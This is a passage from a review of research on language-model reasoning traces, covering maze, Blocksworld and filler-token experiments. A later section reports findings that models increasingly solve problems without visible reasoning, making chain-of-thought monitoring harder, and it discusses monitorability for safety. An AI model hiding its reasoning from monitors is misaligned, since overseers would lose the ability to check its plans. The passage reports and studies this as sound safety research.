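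The size of the advantage is less certain. An earlier version of the paper, which also used 500,000 Wilson mazes but fewer training steps, reported 70.3% for swapped traces and 31.9% for correct ones. In the 2026 journal version, the gap is about three points, perhaps because correct traces take longer to learn from. The earlier version also tested Sokoban. On a set of harder puzzles, models trained on correct traces solved 1.1%, those trained on swapped traces solved 2.3%, and a model trained without traces solved 18.1%. The first two scores are too low to compare the two kinds of trace, but they suggest that training on traces can sometimes hurt performance.

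Accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces rose from zero, then recovered as it approached 100%. The researchers suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. Perhaps a model trained on both kinds of trace can't learn whether to rely on them, while one trained only on irrelevant traces learns to ignore their content.

### Adding reinforcement learning

Commercial reasoning models are trained to do more than imitate traces, so the researchers trained their models further with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method similar to the R1 training described earlier.

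Accuracy rose, but trace validity didn't reliably rise with it. The Wilson model with correct traces improved from 79.9% to 89.6% accuracy on Wilson mazes, while its traces stayed about as valid as before. The Searchformer-style model improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own kind of maze, but the share of its correct plans that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

That fall probably comes more from newly solved mazes with invalid traces than from valid traces becoming invalid. Multiplying the percentages shows that the model solved 46% of all the mazes with a valid trace before reinforcement learning and 39% afterwards, while the share it solved with an invalid trace rose from 11% to 50%. The most common error after training was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list. A model could make this error by leaving out a line of bookkeeping while still exploring sensible cells, so some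 of these traces may have been useful without being valid A*.

The models trained on swapped traces improved too. The Wilson version reached 99.5% on Wilson mazes, still without writing a single valid trace.

### Backtracking and repetition

If a trace can help without being correct, any extra text might help too. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) tested this on a simpler problem, finding a route with the lowest total edge weight through a network with up to seven layers. They trained small models on five kinds of trace, using the same total number of training tokens for each kind. All the traces contained only correct steps and led to a route with the lowest total weight.

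| Training trace | Average steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer | 33 | Good |
| Random order | 43 | Worse than layer by layer |
| Depth-first, with backtracking | 58 | Best |
| Layer by layer, each step written twice | 65 | Slightly worse than layer by layer |
| Layer by layer, steps repeated at random | 65 | Much worse, with frequent loops |

The depth-first traces are about 75% longer than the layer-by-layer ones because the search follows one route to the end and later has to revise the costs it recorded. The model trained on the depth-first traces still did best, even though it was trained on about a third fewer networks for the same number of tokens. Length alone can't explain this result, since the repeated steps made traces even longer and didn't help.

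Alberghi and colleagues think the depth-first traces are easier to learn because each step usually extends the one before, which makes the next token easier to predict. The models' confidence in their next tokens fits this explanation. If it is right, the longer traces helped mainly during training, and a trained model wouldn't necessarily solve more problems if it were made to write more.

The randomly repeated steps had a worse effect. When the model always chose the most likely token, it wrote 231 steps on average, over three times as many as in its training traces, and found the best route only 18% of the time. When it chose tokens with some randomness, it wrote 74 steps and found the best route 81% of the time. Most of the extra steps seem to have been loops, like those of the small reasoning models on AIME problems.

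### What dots can compute

Repeating steps is a poor way to use extra tokens, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* found problems that a model can solve when the extra tokens are only dots. In one of them, the model gets a list of digit groups and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. A 34-million-parameter model reached 100% with dots and did badly without them, even after five times as many training steps. The model can use each dot to compute the sum of one pair of groups, and the next layer then checks whether a third group brings any of those sums to zero.

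The dots work here because the model can sum all the pairs in parallel. But learning to use them was hard. The training data had to include written solutions that broke the problem into independent parts. Ordinary step-by-step solutions, in which later steps depend on earlier results, weren't enough.

Each step of A* depends on earlier ones, since the costs found so far determine which cell it expands next. So dots shouldn't be able to replace its trace on mazes of unlimited size. But a 30×30 grid has only 900 cells, which may be few enough for a parallel method. The thousands of tokens in a swapped trace could let the model examine many parts of the maze at once, and the plan then adds one sequential step per move. This is a guess, and the difficulty of learning to use dots counts against it. Training the same model with rows of dots as long as the A* traces would test it directly.

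Large models now get a small benefit from such filler without special training. In 2024, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from it on standard tests. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that dots or counting raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70% on a two-step question about the position of a letter. Fifty dots raised its score by only three points, from 21.1% to 24.1%, when it had to add two recalled facts. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the model uses the extra tokens to work on the question.

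### How far the results apply to large reasoning models

The maze models learned only a made-up language of 944 tokens. A large reasoning model is first trained on a vast amount of text, and reinforcement learning then shapes its traces without a reference algorithm. The experiments on small models show what a transformer can do, but their percentages may not hold for R1 or Gemini.

Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model already trained on ordinary text, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. They wrote the A* traces as English sentences.

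| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The paper describes these results as largely consistent with those of the small models, citing the large improvement from swapped traces over the untuned model, which solved 1.3% of the Wilson mazes. But fine-tuning this model on plans alone improved it just as much, and on the drunkard's-walk mazes swapped traces did much worse than plans alone. Correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes, and every correct plan on the Wilson and depth-first mazes followed a valid trace. Large reasoning models seem more likely to resemble Qwen than the models trained from scratch, though Qwen may have seen mazes before and was not trained with reinforcement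 learning in this test.

Experiments on arithmetic also suggest that content matters. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that deleting everything except the numbers and symbols from written solutions had little effect on accuracy, and concludes that a trace mainly stores intermediate results. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation whatever they mean in English, so a trace that reads like a mistake could still hold what the model needs. Swapped traces are hard to fit with this idea because the maze didn't help predict the trace during training, so imitation alone wouldn't teach a model to store anything about the maze there. Reinforcement learning could, since it strengthens whatever tends to come before a correct plan.

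R1's training also rewarded answers without checking the steps, so the traces of large models may well become less reliable as records of what they compute, too. Trace length may be more reliable, but the evidence comes from familiar tasks. Gemini's rate of about 47 tokens per action came from problems it had solved in a familiar domain, and the maze model's trace lengths followed A*'s search effort on familiar mazes. On an unfamiliar problem that a model fails, a long trace may only mean that the model got stuck.

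## What reasoning text and internal activity show about search

Token counts don't show whether a model compared plans, so some researchers have read the text that models write on Blocksworld, and others have measured a model's internal activity while it writes.

### Gemini's text

Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often followed the table-first procedure strictly on their Blocksworld tasks. It took apart even towers that were already partly correct, and didn't move blocks straight to their final places.

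By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro cleared only the blocks above each target on the problems in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. The goals may explain the difference, because they mention only a few blocks and the rest can stay where they are. On the b3 problem, Gemini wrote that it would trace the stack above b3 and then listed the blocks. It did the same for b16, set out four stages and checked the plan twice. It never mentioned a second way to solve the problem.

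The published text doesn't show the tracing itself, though. Gemini had to pick the relevant facts out of a shuffled list of 57, but the text goes straight from the announcement to the finished list. Bohnet and colleagues suspect that the model made repeated lookups in between, but they can't check because Google's interface gave them only a summary of the reasoning. A summary could easily leave out abandoned alternatives, which makes it a poor place to look for search. Corrêa and colleagues describe Gemini as exposing its reasoning tokens, but they also used the official interface, so they probably read summaries too.

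This summary isn't a reliable record of the plan. Its list of actions stops at step 20 of 22, and that step puts down b2 although the hand is holding b21. The paper may have cut the list short. By a rough count, the summary is nearly 1,000 tokens long. The whole trace would be about that long at Gemini's average of 47 tokens per action, so the real trace was probably longer than that average suggests.

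Bohnet and colleagues consider two explanations of how Gemini finds the right blocks. In the first, the model simulates the plan step by step and uses its text as working memory. In the second, its internal representation places blocks from the same tower close together, so it can find the right one directly. They favour the first because the text lists the blocks in order and token use grows with the length of the plan. Earlier work had found the second kind of representation only for networks of links that a model learned in training, not for ones it read in a prompt.

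Bohnet and colleagues are puzzled by how Gemini, under the first explanation, finds each fact without scanning the whole list. But a transformer compares the current token with all earlier ones in a single pass, so it can look up which block is on b3 without writing anything. Neither explanation involves choosing between plans, and the researchers can't rule out that the model is repeating a fixed pattern of actions.

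### Sorting the steps of a trace

The full traces of open models are available, so a program can in principle label each step as new, repeated, backtracked or wrong. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, give the most explicit scheme. They treat a trace as a sequence of states and call it systematic if each state is directly reachable from the one before, the sequence reaches a goal, and every state is necessary, meaning that removing it would break the sequence or lose a goal or a dead end. They call any other exploration wandering and list eight ways it can go wrong. None of their eight tasks is a planning problem, so the Blocksworld examples here are only illustrations.

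| Failure | What it would look like in Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Boundary violation | Moving a block that isn't in the problem |
| Procedure omission | Never considering one of the blocks that could move |
| Incorrect backtracking | Undoing an action but leaving the block in the wrong place |
| State revisitation | Trying an arrangement again after rejecting it |
| Infinite self-loop | Lifting and replacing one block until the tokens run out |
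| State staleness | Treating orange as covered after blue has gone |
| Execution error | Misreading which block is on top |
| Unfaithful conclusion | Finding a valid plan and submitting a different one |

The list is useful, but the definition is too strict for studying search. A* is a textbook example of systematic search, but it jumps between distant states on its open list, so its trace fails the first condition. In the blue-and-orange problem, a model that considers lifting red and drops the idea fails the third condition, because holding red is neither a goal nor a dead end. Under this definition, such a sensible comparison of alternatives would count as wandering.

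Lu and colleagues told models to write each step in a fixed format so that the traces could be checked. One model had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. It kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19, once with the terms in a different order, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). In another trace for the same numbers, a model alternated between two ideas 90 times and ran out of tokens. These are clear examples of tokens that add nothing to a search, but the paper's main measurement is of something else.

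Researchers measured solution coverage by asking six models, including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of some items, then calculating the share each model found. Coverage eventually fell for all six as the number of orderings grew, and it fell faster for smaller models. Limits on output length may be part of the reason. The open models that the researchers ran themselves could write at most 32,768 tokens. At ten tokens per ordering, that is enough for only about 3,300 orderings, and seven different items have 5,040.

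Lu and colleagues also give a simple formula for why wandering can go unnoticed. A solver searches a tree that splits in two at every step, and *m* of the endings at depth *d* are solutions. If it overlooks a branch with probability *p* at each split, and *q* = 1 − *p*, its chance of finding a solution is

1 − (1 − *q*^(*d* − 1))^*m*.

With *p* at 5%, this gives:

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
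|---|---|---|
| 11 | 60% | 99.99% |
| 51 | 8% | 55% |
| 101 | 0.6% | 6% |

The formula treats the solutions as independent, although two solutions on the same branch would be lost together. The general point still holds, and it applies well to Blocksworld. Problems with an open table have many valid plans, and overlooking a move never makes the goal unreachable. A model that searches carelessly could therefore score well on PlanBench's main test and do badly only when the checker requires the shortest plan.

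*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, by Dmitrii Kharlapenko and colleagues, comes closest to describing search in full Blocksworld traces. They read traces that DeepSeek models and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen family, wrote on Mystery Blocksworld. In the first half of a typical trace, the model compares the starting state with the goal, then alternates between working backwards from the goal and trying actions to see where they lead. In the second half, it builds sequences of actions, rebuilds them when it finds a conflict, and checks the result.

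Proposing a sequence and rebuilding it after a conflict is search, at least in a loose sense. But the researchers identified these phases by hand and don't report how many plans were new, repeated or rejected. ARBOR's trees for Qwen3-8B on PlanBench rarely branched, which suggests little search. The models and the wording differ, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Some of the text on Mystery problems is about the rules rather than plans. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) prints parts of an R1 trace for a problem that takes four actions. At one point R1 writes that an action might remove a fact about any object or about a specific one. Near the end it checks a complete four-action plan, finds that every step works, writes the plan out again and starts checking it from step one.

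### How QwQ's internal representations change

To study what happens inside QwQ during those long traces, Kharlapenko and colleagues made 300 four-block puzzles and restated each in 15 invented vocabularies, with five more vocabularies for extra tests. QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary versions, using an average of 3,633 tokens, but 35% in the original Mystery wording, using an average of 16,186.

The choice of words mattered enormously, although the puzzles and their shortest plans stayed the same.

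| Words for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Solved |
|---|---|
| Random strings | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast (original Mystery) | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

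Surprisingly, when given the random strings, QwQ recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, translated the strings into the usual actions, and finished in about 2,000 tokens, fewer than it used on the ordinary wording. The researchers suspect that its training data included some version of the disguised puzzle. They also think that words with coherent meanings, such as the gardening terms, make it harder to learn the new meanings. This fits the results at the bottom of the table, but the cooking words are coherent too, and QwQ did about as well with them as with nonsense words.

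The internal measurements track how the model's representation of each action word changes over the trace. At every layer, a transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. At regular points in the trace, the researchers averaged the vectors for each action word and subtracted the average over all the actions, which leaves what is distinctive about each. They then compared the results across vocabularies. "Attack" and "illuminate" both stand for picking up a block, so their vectors should become more alike if the model is learning the rules.

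The similarity between the vectors for matching actions rose until about 7,000 tokens and then levelled off, typically around when QwQ stopped examining single actions and began building chains of them. The vectors for different actions remained less similar. The vectors also came to resemble those from ordinary Blocksworld.

This adaptation doesn't require training as a reasoning model. When the researchers fed QwQ's traces to its base model, the vectors converged in much the same way, but slightly more slowly. Yet Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size and family, solved none of the Mystery puzzles when it had to write its own text. Converging vectors are therefore not enough to solve the puzzle. They may converge partly because the trace by then describes each action in similar terms.

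To test whether the vectors matter, the researchers changed them while the model was running. In the main experiment, they took vectors from late in successful traces and mixed them, at one-third weight, into the vectors for matching words between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of new traces. If the late vectors contain what the model has learned about the rules, supplying them early should help.

The paper's main result is an increase in accuracy from 33% to as much as 43% on the original Mystery vocabulary, but this is the best result from several layers on the vocabulary that improved most. Averaged over 14 vocabularies, three of the eight conditions showed statistically significant gains, of 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. None would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. Random vectors at the same depth as the best average result lowered accuracy slightly, which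 suggests that the gain there did not come from adding just any vector. In the later layers, though, vectors assigned to the wrong actions helped about as much as the right ones.

Removing the learned vectors gave somewhat better evidence. Subtracting them between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. The researchers also replaced the words' vectors with averages from all the vocabularies, and the model did better when these averages matched the right actions than when they didn't. But it kept reasonable accuracy even when every action had the same vector, so it evidently had other ways to tell the actions apart.

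The experiments give fair evidence that these internal changes help a little. They don't measure search, because the vectors represent what an action means, not where the blocks are or which plans the model is considering. But they help explain token use on Mystery problems. QwQ wrote about 12,500 more tokens on these than on ordinary Blocksworld, and its representations of the actions took about 7,000 tokens to settle. A good part of the extra text therefore seems to go towards learning the rules, which is useful computation that a count of node expansions would miss.

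### Reasoning without visible text

Some of a model's computation never appears in its text. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its pre-release tests of new models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

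One of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the test managed problems of about six minutes. (The times are estimates of difficulty.)

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, reports that models reason better without visible text when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more capable.

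A token count measures how many passes a model made, but not how much useful work it did in each. Suppose that in the blue-and-orange problem one model writes out three possible first moves and rejects two, while a stronger one compares all three within a single pass and writes only "unstack blue from orange". Both models compared the same moves, but the second trace is shorter. So a newer model that uses fewer tokens on a problem hasn't necessarily done less work to solve it.

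It also weakens an inference from Gemini's token use. Gemini uses a steady number of tokens per action, which rules out a written search through the alternatives. The model could still make a limited comparison within each forward pass, because that would not change the token count.

However, the fixed depth of a pass limits such hidden work, and visible tokens made a large difference to GPT-5.5's performance on the picture mazes. AISI's figures are for mathematics, so showing an equally large improvement on Blocksworld would require a separate test. The simplest test would be to ask for plans with no reasoning text and measure how the limit on plan length changes from one model to the next. Even then, the model would still run one pass for each token of the plan, so a long plan would leave plenty of room to compute.

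### The argument against calling traces "thinking"

In a 2026 ICML position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that words such as "thinking" encourage users and researchers to draw conclusions from intermediate tokens that the evidence doesn't support. Their claim is narrower than the paper's title, since they accept that the tokens improve accuracy and that some passages may be meaningful. They object to relying on that meaning, or on the length of the text, without a check.

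The paper bases its argument on a stage of R1's training in which a program rewards correct answers and ignores the reasoning steps, so nothing in that stage pushes the steps to be valid. Any resemblance to human reasoning could come from imitating human text. The paper also disputes DeepSeek's reading of R1's "aha" as a sign of sudden insight, arguing that the model has no internal state that such a moment could change and that the next pass differs only in having one more token of input.

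That reply goes too far. An extra token can change everything the model writes next, and the pass that produced "aha" may have detected a real error. The QwQ experiments also show that a model's representation of a word can change considerably during a trace. The reply is right only in the weaker sense that writing "aha" doesn't prove any of this happened.

The next premise is that models can reach correct answers through invalid steps, as shown in tasks where researchers can check both. The main evidence is the maze work by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which small models did well after training on traces that belonged to other mazes. The position paper also cites a study of question answering that divided each question into parts a program could check. Llama and Qwen models often gave a correct answer after incorrect steps, and models trained on incorrect steps with correct answers did better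 than those trained on correct steps.

It also cites Dualformer, a version of Searchformer trained on A\* traces with steps removed. This is weaker support, because a trace with missing steps can still contain useful information. And Qwen3-8B, when fine-tuned on mazes, generally did better with correct traces than with swapped ones.

The premise most relevant to token budgets is that length doesn't measure effort. Besides the easy mazes on which a small model wrote until it hit its limit, the paper cites R1's training method, which divides the reward for an answer equally among its tokens. The researchers say this encourages longer text. If a wrong answer incurs a penalty of 1, each token of a 1,000-token trace receives a thousandth of it and each token of a 10,000-token trace a ten-thousandth, so training discourages the longer failure less per token. This could lengthen traces even if the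 extra text did nothing, and it may be one reason failed runs are often so long.

The last premise concerns users. In one of the group's studies, people who couldn't check an answer trusted it more when they saw the trace or a summary of it, whether or not the answer was correct. In another, R1's traces were the most useful for training other models, but people found them the hardest to follow. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that people should verify the answer instead of the trace, and that developers should be free to use intermediate tokens that nobody can read. They suggest treating the tokens as text the model has learned to add to the prompt because it makes a correct answer more likely.

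De Varda and colleagues argued in *PNAS* in 2025 that the "cost of thinking" is similar in reasoning models and people, using token counts as the measure for models. Two replies in 2026 disputed this, one arguing that a correlation doesn't show a shared cause. That objection also applies to planning, because longer Blocksworld plans take more tokens to write whether or not a model searches.

A stronger objection is that filler can't replace the trace on some tasks, as He and colleagues prove, because the tokens there must carry intermediate results. This doesn't directly contradict Kambhampati and colleagues, because the results could be in a form people can't read. But a general theory of traces as helpful prompt additions has to explain how traces carry information from one step to the next.

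Tomek Korbak and colleagues make a more practical case for reasoning text in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which calls readable traces a new but fragile opportunity for safety and urges developers to preserve them. Kambhampati and colleagues take "fragile" as a concession that the link between trace and answer may be illusory. But a fragile link can still make monitoring useful, because traces can reveal bad plans often enough even if some are incomplete or invalid. AISI's results support both sides to some extent, because the institute still treats reasoning text as worth monitoring but finds that the conditions for doing so are getting worse.

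Blocksworld would allow a direct test of whether a model uses what it writes. An experimenter could stop an open model after it has written that the blue block is on the table, change the text to say that the blue block is on the red one, and let the model continue. If its next actions treat the blue block as on the red one, the model is using the written arrangement as its record of the state. If it continues as though the blue block were on the table, it is getting the position from somewhere else, such as the prompt and the earlier actions. Making similar edits to rejected plans would show whether they influence the model's final plan.
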